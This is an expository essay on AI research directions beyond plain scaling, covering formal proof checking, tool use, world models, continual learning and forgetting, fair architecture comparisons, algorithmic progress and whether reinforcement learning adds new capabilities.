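Formal mathematics has a much stricter checker. In a language such as Lean, a small program verifies every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a language model to propose steps and Lean to check them, then trained on the proofs it found. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal standard, although some solutions took days. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the translation still matters because Lean can't detect when a correctly proved statement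 differs from the original question. A year later, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, so a system could perform at this level without a formal checker at answering time.

Search has worked at large scale. Reasoning models often propose, reassess and revise ideas within their chain of thought, and programs that check answers supply the rewards in RLVR. Poetiq reports that its harness, which had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, brought similar gains for Claude Opus 4.5. But Chollet and colleagues think current methods can reliably automate a task only if the training data cover the necessary knowledge and the task provides a verifiable signal of success. Software tests and proofs provide such a signal, but a business strategy provides none or provides it years too late. A checker also cannot help if the model never proposes a correct answer.

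### Tools and symbolic components

Neural networks are unreliable at long, exact calculations because each step carries a small risk of error. A computer running ordinary code has almost no such risk. An agent can therefore write a program, have the harness run it, and read the result as new text in its context.

Even if a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.99 percent of the time, it would list all 32,767 moves for 15 disks correctly only 4 percent of the time. If it instead writes a ten-line program and gets each line right 99 percent of the time, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. With the program, the number of steps the network itself must get right doesn't grow with the number of disks.

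The tool doesn't fix errors made before or after the calculation. In the kiwi problem, a model that decides to subtract the five small kiwis will get the wrong answer even if the tool does the arithmetic correctly.

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic ones such as logic, algebra and computer programs. He says networks learn well from examples but are unreliable on cases that differ from them. A symbolic rule contains variables, so it applies equally to every value. For example, x + 0 = x holds even for a number that nobody has ever written down. On this view, AlphaProof and chatbots that run code support his position, because symbolic software does what the network alone could not.

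Defenders of scaling can reply that such agents are already hybrids, and that scaling made them work. Their developers trained a general network on enormous amounts of text and code, then rewarded it for solving problems with tools, instead of writing rules for each subject by hand. This fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson quite well. The hybrid design also gives Marcus much of what he asked for, so both sides can claim coding agents as a success.

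Researchers still disagree about whether symbols can stay outside the network, in tools it calls, or whether the network also needs them for its own reasoning. An external program works well once someone has stated the problem exactly. It helps less with common sense, where the hard part is deciding which facts and rules apply. The everyday use of agents that run code shows that tools work at large scale, but there is no comparable evidence for putting symbolic rules inside the network.

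### World models that predict abstract states

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action, so that a system can try out plans before it acts. LeCun thinks predicting raw data is a poor way to learn a world model. A model that predicts every pixel in a video of a tree has to guess how each leaf will move, even though that hardly matters to someone walking past.

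His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers describing it, and a copy of the encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor then estimates the second description from the first, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the actual description. The encoder can leave out details that are impossible to predict. Developers have to prevent it from giving every video the same description, which would make prediction trivial. One way is to let the copy that describes the hidden part change only slowly.

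Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a version of it how a robot's actions change the camera image. To control a robot arm, the system takes a picture of the goal and predicts a description of the result of each of many possible movements. It makes the movement whose description is closest to the goal's, then plans again. As Transformer notes, a robot using the model could move objects it had not seen before. In Meta's own tests, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of attempts and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15 percent of attempts with the cup and 10 percent with the box.

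That is a large advantage, but the tasks were simple and there were few attempts. The system also received pictures of intermediate stages, so it didn't have to break the tasks into steps itself. Transformer reports that such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's start-up AMI Labs aims to build general world models that predict the effects of actions, perhaps even outside the physical world, such as when planning a product launch. This goal is not yet evidence that JEPA can replace language models.

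Other world models are already more widely used, for instance to make realistic images and train self-driving cars. Many of them generate raw data, the approach LeCun criticises, so their success supports the idea of world models but not his case for abstract prediction.

### Whether language models already have world models

Predicting text may itself produce a world model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activations. When they changed those activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit. The network had therefore learned to track the board and was using this to predict moves.

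Good prediction does not guarantee that such a model is coherent, however. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. The researchers then tested whether they had learned a consistent map:

- If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
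- If two routes lead to different junctions, the model should recognise continuations that are possible from one but not from the other.

The models did poorly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. These errors mattered in practice, because closing 1 percent of streets reduced one model's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Models trained on random journeys learned a more coherent map than those trained on efficient ones, so the errors were partly due to the training data.

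In a 2025 study, Vafa and others trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The model had learned to continue orbits without learning the law that produces them.

These were small models trained on one kind of sequence, so the results do not show how coherent a frontier model's knowledge of the world is. But the Othello result does show that next-token prediction can produce an internal model, which counts against the strongest form of LeCun's objection. A tester can check any particular system by changing the world slightly, as Vafa's group did by closing streets, and seeing whether the system's predictions remain coherent.

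## Change how the system learns after training

A language model with frozen parameters can keep what it learns after deployment only in its context or in notes that the harness saves. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A larger model with frozen parameters has the same problem.

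Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after training without losing earlier abilities. Researchers disagree about how many tasks need it and whether it requires changing the model's parameters.

### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. Their first attempts were passable but they never improved, whereas his human editors became very good by noticing many small things that worked. He compared giving models written feedback to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing notes on it to the next student. No beginner could play just from reading the notes, however good they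 became. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn a white-collar job as quickly and naturally as a person does.

The saxophone example favours Patel's case because physical skills are unusually hard to put into words. An editor's preferences are easier to write down, and a programmer's are easier still. But Patel also describes coding sessions in which Claude Code undid a hard-won optimization because the summary of the earlier conversation left out the reason for it. Better notes would have prevented that mistake, but whoever writes the notes has to predict what will matter later.

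Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out one reply, which is that if new employees need six months to become useful, a model could keep those six months in its context window. An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words per working day would get through nearly 4 million words in six months, or about 5 million tokens, not counting anything else they saw. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so each new token would need about 50 times as much attention computation as with a context of 100,000 tokens.

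Another reply is that developers could retrain models often. In a comment on Patel's essay, an AI 2027 co-author suggests adding a fine-tuning run every week, and later every day, using data from real work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in another comment that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning, which is largely noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree. He also thought something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding 2025 models back on most useful tasks.

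### Why continued training causes forgetting

When a network trains on a new task, it often loses its ability to do an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the tasks share parameters, and training adjusts them only for the new task.

Training a model on a new task can make it fail an old one, even if the model has only two parameters, u and v. Suppose task A needs u + v = 2, and task B needs u = 3. The model starts with u = 1 and v = 1, so it gets A right. Training on B alone raises u to 3 and leaves v at 1, because v has no effect on B. The sum is now 4, so the model fails A. With u = 3 and v = −1 it could do both tasks, but training will reach those values only if it also includes examples of A.

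Mixing in old examples, known as replay, is a common remedy. It becomes harder as a model accumulates experience, because there is more to rehearse. Modern models also go through several kinds of training, and replay has to preserve the results of all of them.

Forgetting can be severe even after a small update. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 new facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 percent. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71 percent.

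### Whether scale preserves the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes harder to teach it anything new. This is different from forgetting, because a network could remember everything and still have stopped learning.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger models avoid plasticity loss. They trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that represents tokens). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then repeated the sequence. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy,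 so the main model never learned Vietnamese and each test measured how well it could learn a new language.

All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones held out longer. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The largest first improved by more than 1.5 percent, because knowing other languages helped. A power law describes when the decline began:

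T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model has read, and P is the number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times as many parameters can read only about 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot solve the problem.

That is right for a model that has to keep learning indefinitely, but a delay may be enough for one that developers replace after a few years. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters starts to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters after about 80 trillion. If developers first trained the larger model on 10 trillion tokens, they could update it with about 70 trillion more before it declined. However, the figure for 100 billion parameters is a 300-fold extrapolation, and two of the eight model sizes fit the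 curve poorly.

The measure also combines the benefit of learning other languages, which makes Vietnamese easier to learn, with the loss of plasticity, which makes it harder. Performance starts to decline when the loss outweighs the benefit, so larger models may decline later partly because they benefit from the other languages for longer.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause. The researchers looked inside the networks for an explanation. They found more inactive units, and some attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly or fixed it on very few tokens, but none of these changes consistently matched the decline in plasticity.

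This study shows that a developer who plans to keep updating a model should check whether it can still learn, as well as what it has forgotten. It doesn't show that today's largest models have reached a structural limit.

### Notes compared with changes to the parameters

The simplest remedy is to have the harness save notes without changing the model's parameters. When a new task begins, the harness adds either all the notes or only the relevant ones to the prompt. People can read and correct the notes, and deleting one doesn't affect the others.

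*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. The model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only self-distillation left all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changes the parameters while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers.

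The methods ranked differently when the task was to update facts. The test covered facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the changed facts best but scored only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation, which had done best before, cut the score on stable facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning coped better with changed facts but did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise.

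These results probably understate how well notes work. GEPA carried a single prompt from one stage to the next, so it could overwrite the finance advice while optimizing for biology. A harness that kept a separate page for each subject would have avoided this. Notes also helped in the test closest to real use, in which an agent carried out linked tasks in an email program. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent.

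*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for changing the parameters. The system trains an agent in the background while it works, and reuses stored experience. On one adversarial task, the agent carried over more of what it learned to later situations and forgot less than an agent that learned only from its context.

### Training while reading

Test-time training updates a model's parameters as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use a transformer that can attend only to about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, the model takes a training step on the text it has just read, so its parameters can retain information from text it can no longer attend to. These steps change only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of those layers is paired with a fixed layer that protects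 what the model learned in pre-training.

Ordinary pre-training doesn't prepare a model to update its parameters as it reads, because it rewards good predictions from fixed parameters. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate this process during training and adjust the starting parameters so that the model predicts well after the updates.

With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and processed the context 2.7 times as fast. But it could recall a number hidden in those 128,000 tokens only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. Its attention window covers about 6 percent of the text, so the model probably found the number only when it was inside that window. The updates seem to preserve the gist of a text but not arbitrary facts from it.

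The method also starts from the same parameters for each new text, so it is an alternative to a long context but does not by itself give a model lasting memory.

### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduce forgetting by changing very few parameters. They replace one layer of the network with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. When a new fact arrives, training changes only the 500 slots that are most specific to it. The score for each slot is

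(slot's share of all uses in the new batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 sample batches, a slot that all of them use scores log(1) = 0, so training leaves it alone. A slot that only nine of them use has its share multiplied by log(1001/10), or 4.6. In the example with two parameters, this would amount to finding a parameter for task B that task A doesn't need.

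After training on the same 1,000 facts, the model's general-knowledge score fell by 11 percent instead of 89, and the model learned at least as much. The choice of which slots to update mattered, because updating every slot in use still caused catastrophic forgetting.

The original method needs a model that had memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pre-trained models and also reports little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged GSM8K performance. Both studies mainly test facts, and a skill such as editing in someone's style may not fit into a few hundred slots.

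### Models that write their own training data

Fine-tuning a model on a document often teaches it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model questions about passages it couldn't see while answering. Training the model directly on a passage beforehand raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 percent.

Their system, SEAL, has the model write out the passage's implications, then trains it on both the passage and those statements. This raised accuracy to 39.7 percent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the statements that led to the best answers after training, which raised accuracy to 47.0 percent. Using statements written by the much stronger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3 percent.

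SEAL also did well on ARC puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before reinforcement learning. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that this 1-billion-parameter model could solve with the right training.

SEAL does not prevent forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Judging each set of statements also takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train and test a model each time. Someone also has to supply questions for every passage.

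### Memory at several speeds

Behrouz and colleagues at Google trace the problem to how fast a transformer's parts change. The information that attention uses changes with every token, while the parameters that store long-term knowledge stay frozen. The brain, by contrast, seems to consolidate memories at many speeds.

Their model, Hope, fills the gap with a series of memory blocks. Some update often, so they adapt quickly but soon forget, while others update rarely and keep knowledge for longer. If a fast block loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one. Hope also learns how to change its own update rule. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning a new language and answering questions about new documents, but they present Hope as a proof of concept.

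### From small experiments to products

The experiments with test-time training, sparse memory and SEAL used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these methods works on a frontier model over months of use.

Some people expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that continual learning may not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Patel also expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

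Products with this name exist, but they do something more modest. In January 2026, Datawizz (2026) announced Continuous Learning, a service for companies that run specialized language models. It turns users' corrections and complaints into training data and tests each new version of the model before release. This amounts to frequent retraining, and the company published no results with the announcement. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes an MVTec feature that adapts industrial image-recognition software to changes in production.

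Narrow systems like these may benefit first because their tasks change in predictable ways. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Cost-related measures were more than 40 percent lower with continual learning than with the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning.

Developers also have a practical reason to keep parameters fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one version of a model. If the parameters change every day, earlier results no longer apply to the current model. Notes can also change a system's behaviour, but a reviewer can at least read them.

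### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example, is separate from whether the learning lasts. A system could remember everything it learned and still need thousands of examples for each new skill.

Patel's article on learning on the job says models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but the ratio depends heavily on what one counts. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of 20. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read about 7.5 trillion words, or 50,000 times as many.

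Like the comparison between learner drivers and Waymo's cars, this count leaves out what people learn by seeing and moving, and whatever evolution built into the brain. It also doesn't account for how much more the model has to learn, since no 20-year-old knows dozens of languages and the basics of every science. It would be fairer to give an adult and a trained model the same unfamiliar task and count the examples each needs.

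Developers can also accept some inefficiency, because a model learns once and millions of people then use it. Inefficient learning is still a problem when a model has to pick up one editor's taste or one company's customs, because there may be only a few dozen examples.

Greenblatt expects AI systems to get around poor sample efficiency with extra compute, more data and practice environments. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon. He argues that a run of that size would make a model vastly superhuman if it could learn as efficiently as a person from the same amount of computation. Today's methods are evidently far less efficient than that.

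The ARC puzzles provide a small test of sample efficiency, because a developer can train a network from scratch on about a thousand of them. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde reports scoring 44 percent on the public puzzles after training for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network is a fairly ordinary transformer without recurrence, yet it matches the Tiny Recursive Model. mvakde also objects to calling that model a 7-million-parameter network, since its lookup tables hold roughly 100 million more. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu (2026) treats the grids as pictures and reaches 60.4 percent, also without any other training data.

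So transformers can learn from little data in a narrow domain, but their designers helped them considerably. The score of mvakde's network fell to 24 percent when it no longer received positions in a form suited to grids. The network also trained on recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of the puzzles, which gave it more data and helped it learn which changes don't matter. Both networks train on the example pairs of the puzzles they are about to solve. The model page *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a 50-million-parameter network scores 9 percent with a single answer and 47.75 percent with such training and 128 candidate answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra candidates.

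Results on the same page suggest that a larger network can learn from less data. A network with 440 million parameters scored 9.25 percent after training on 0.8 billion tokens, while the 50-million-parameter network needed 3 billion tokens to reach 9 percent. The larger network used over twice the compute. These are single, self-reported runs at low scores, so they only hint that scaling improves sample efficiency.

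### How to test for continual learning

1. Choose a skill that the model cannot already have, such as programming in an invented language or editing in the style of a fictional company. Check that it fails beforehand.

2. Give the same experience to four copies of the model. One updates its parameters. The second keeps them frozen but can write and retrieve notes, organised by subject. The third has the full record in its context, if it fits. The last gets nothing. Use the same compute for each of the first three as far as possible.

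3. End the session, remove the teaching material and test the skill in a new conversation. Include familiar tasks, changed ones, and ones that require combining the new skill with an old one. If the copy with notes does as well as the copy with new parameters, the original limit was in the set-up, and there is no need to change how the model learns.

4. Repeat this with several skills in sequence, and test all of them after each stage. The scores might look like this:

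| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| After skill 1 | 70% | 35% | 25% |
| After skill 2 | 60% | 80% | 35% |
| After skill 3 | 50% | 75% | 85% |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calculates two quantities from such a table. Backward transfer is the average change in the scores for earlier skills between when the model learns each one and the end of training. Here skill 1 lost 20 points and skill 2 lost 5, for an average of −12.5. Forward transfer is the average gain in a skill before the model trains on it. Skill 2 gained 5 points and skill 3 gained 10, for an average of 7.5. A model that learned nothing would forget nothing, so the evaluation should also include the gain from each skill's own training.

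5. Test old abilities that were not part of the sequence, including mathematics, coding and the refusal of dangerous requests. An update that teaches a house style could weaken any of them.

6. Check plasticity by comparing how much training the last skill takes with how much a fresh copy of the original model needs for it. Vary the order of the skills between runs, so that an easy last skill does not hide a loss.

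## Test whether a change does more than extra scale would

Recurrence, search, memory slots and new kinds of training all take extra compute or work. A looped model uses more computation for every token, and researchers may tune a new design for months. If the new design then beats an ordinary transformer, the reason may be the design itself, or it may be the extra compute and tuning. A fair test gives the transformer the same amount of both.

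### How to set up the comparison

1. Match the total compute. Count the computation used while answering, and the cost of any training data that another model wrote. If a new method takes eight times as much computation per answer, let the old model make eight attempts with the same checker, or test a larger version of it.

2. Tune both sides equally. Settings that suit one design may not suit the other, so search for good settings separately for each, with the same effort.

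3. Test at several sizes, and use the results to predict a larger run before training it.

4. Remove one component at a time. A new design usually combines several changes, and the one in its name may not be the one that helps.

5. Choose the tasks beforehand. If a useless change has a 5 percent chance of appearing to help on each of 20 independent tasks, there is a 64 percent chance that it will appear to help on at least one.

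### A constant gain or a steeper curve

A change that lowers the loss can be equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute, or to a multiple that increases as models grow. Suppose that a design's reducible loss, the part above the floor in the scaling formula, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A change that cuts the reducible loss by 5 percent at every size is then equivalent to multiplying compute by (1/0.95)^(1/0.05), or about 2.8, at every size. A developer with 2.8 times the compute could reach the same loss without the change.

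Now suppose that another change raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 and makes no difference at the starting size. After the new design's compute has grown by a factor r, the old design needs r^(0.06/0.05) = r^1.2 times the starting compute to match it. The advantage is therefore r^0.2, which keeps growing:

| Compute, relative to the start | Advantage of the 5% lower loss | Advantage of the steeper curve |
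|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 15.8 |

A researcher who tests both changes at the starting size will keep the first and discard the second, even though the second becomes better after compute has grown about 170-fold.

### One change at a time

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, follow most of this procedure. They start from the usual looped design, in which a middle block of layers runs several times, and separate its parts. One part is a boundary operator, which rescales the model's internal state and adds back the output of the first layers, both before each pass through the middle block and before the last layers. Another is weight sharing, where every pass uses the same parameters. They also test growth, where the model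 starts training with two passes and switches to four partway through.

They tuned every design separately, including the amount of text per parameter, and trained each one at a range of sizes. The table shows how many times more compute an ordinary transformer needs to reach the same loss. The compute figures are the ordinary transformer's:

| Design | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
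| More layers for its width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and two passes, each with its own parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing from two passes to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth brings a constant gain, while the operator and growth bring gains that increase with compute. Sharing weights between two passes carries a compute penalty of 6 to 8 percent, so a looped model with two passes has an advantage of about 1.10 at the small end and 1.26 at the large end, almost exactly what the operator achieves without a loop. Someone who compared only the looped model with an ordinary transformer would have wrongly attributed this advantage to the loop.

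Tuning mattered as much as the design. The improvement in the exponent disappeared when the researchers used the ordinary transformer's settings for the model with the operator.

The result also depends on which resource is scarce. Looping did help when there were only 100 million tokens of text, repeated ten times, because it adds computation without adding parameters that could memorize the text. An unlooped model needed 2.2 times the compute to match the looped one, even with its main safeguard against memorization tuned at each size.

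To test their forecast, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fits. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They put its advantage over an ordinary transformer at 1.8 and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. But the large run tested only the growing model's curve. The ordinary transformer's loss at that size is an extrapolation, so the 1.8 is less certain than the forecast's success suggests.

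The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched GPT-3 13B on a set of language tasks with about a twentieth of the compute. Growth doesn't explain most of that gap, because GPT-3 is a 2020 model trained on different data. Compared with an ordinary transformer trained on the same text, the model needed an estimated 2.5 to 3.5 times less compute to perform equally well on those tasks.

### How much past progress depended on scale

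By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. Most of the changes they tested on small models improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Gains measured one at a time can overlap, so a full test also needs a run with all the changes combined.

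The move from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with compute. In these experiments, reducible loss fell with compute with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The transformer's advantage is how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, so these exponents imply that it grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The fitted curves give an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

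At 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that depend on scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla balance between parameters and text. The total is less reliable than this share. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than such a model needs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves must match the loss measured at small scale. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also make their curve steeper.

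Gundlach and colleagues class the improvements to transformers since 2017 as constant gains because the exponents with and without them, 0.093 and 0.089, differ by only about 4 percent. But the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 in Chen's experiments also implies an exponent about 4 percent higher, and Chen and colleagues call that a steeper curve. Such a difference is hard to detect over a hundredfold range of compute, but over a billionfold range it would multiply the advantage by about 2.5. Anyone who claims that a gain is constant should therefore give the range of compute over which it was measured.

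The choice of baseline can also create apparent progress. As mixture-of-experts transformers are trained with more and more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. The baseline should be the best alternative design available to developers today.

### When the ranking changes with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs. The best design changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which came out of an automated search for better architectures, is one example. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored as follows:

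| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

Its early lead was small, and its tiny and small versions had 19 and 32 percent more parameters than the matching ordinary transformers. All ten designs also used the same optimizer and number of training steps, which may have favoured the ordinary transformer. Some of the reversals could therefore reflect tuning, but the lesson about testing at one size still holds.

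Designs with the same pre-training loss can also perform differently on tasks, so a new architecture has to be tested on both. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in part of the network with a simpler way of combining tokens, had the same loss as the large ordinary transformer. After fine-tuning on GLUE, an easier set of language tasks, the MLP-Mixer scored 57.3 and the transformer scored 86.4.

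Careful small experiments can still find changes that matter at scale. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal numbers before each layer with ones that rescale them afterwards. After thorough tuning, they found that rescaling before each layer worked better as models grew. The field had once taken years to settle which method was better.

Some designs fail at scale for reasons unrelated to their central idea, so a failed large run is evidence against a design only after researchers have ruled those reasons out. The internal signals may grow or shrink until training becomes unstable, or the optimizer may stop making progress. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale a transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent and large batches, although transformers scale well with other optimizers. A programming error may also leak a trace of the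 next token into the input. A small model may never learn to use the leak, while a large one learns to copy the token and then fails when generating text. A large run can also fail because the training data contain nothing more to learn or because the objective has an easy shortcut.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026) describes her main examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker also finds smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

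This is good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to quality. It is weaker evidence against scaling, because the comparisons change the data and the training method along with the size. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times the training compute, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Training on more text per parameter is still scaling in the narrow sense. Within the Llama 3 family, where training methods are similar, the 70-billion-parameter model beats the 8-billion one. Better methods have improved performance at a given scale, but larger models still do better than smaller ones trained the same way.

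### Whether reinforcement learning adds a capability

RLVR raises scores in mathematics and coding, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have become more likely to give solutions it already produced occasionally. Pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, seems able to distinguish these explanations.

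Here is an invented example. On a test of 100 problems, a base model has a 10 percent chance per attempt on 80 of them and no chance on the rest. After RLVR, the model has a 90 percent chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% |
| 14 | 62% | 60% |
| 50 | 80% | 60% |

For someone who needs one answer, the trained model is far better. But the base model can solve 20 problems that the trained one can no longer solve. In this example, RLVR has made the model more reliable on a smaller set of problems.

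The comparison with extra compute depends on the checker. With 11 attempts per question and a perfect checker, the base model would match the RLVR-trained model's 54 percent. If every attempt uses the same amount of compute and training uses the same compute as 10 million attempts, RLVR uses less compute in total after a million questions. Without a checker, the extra attempts help much less.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported real crossings of this kind in 2025. In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, RLVR models were ahead when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that current RLVR mostly makes solutions the base model already had more likely, while training on a stronger model's worked solutions could add new ones.

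Later that year, researchers at NVIDIA replied that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most on the tasks where the base model had done worst. This is evidence against the general claim that RLVR cannot extend what a model can do, but it is compatible with Yue's results for shorter training.

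Neither result settles what "new" means. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true chance of success could still be about 1 percent. Small improvements on each step of a problem can also add up to a large improvement on the whole. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the accuracy per step to 95 percent, the model succeeds 60 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for any practical purpose the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

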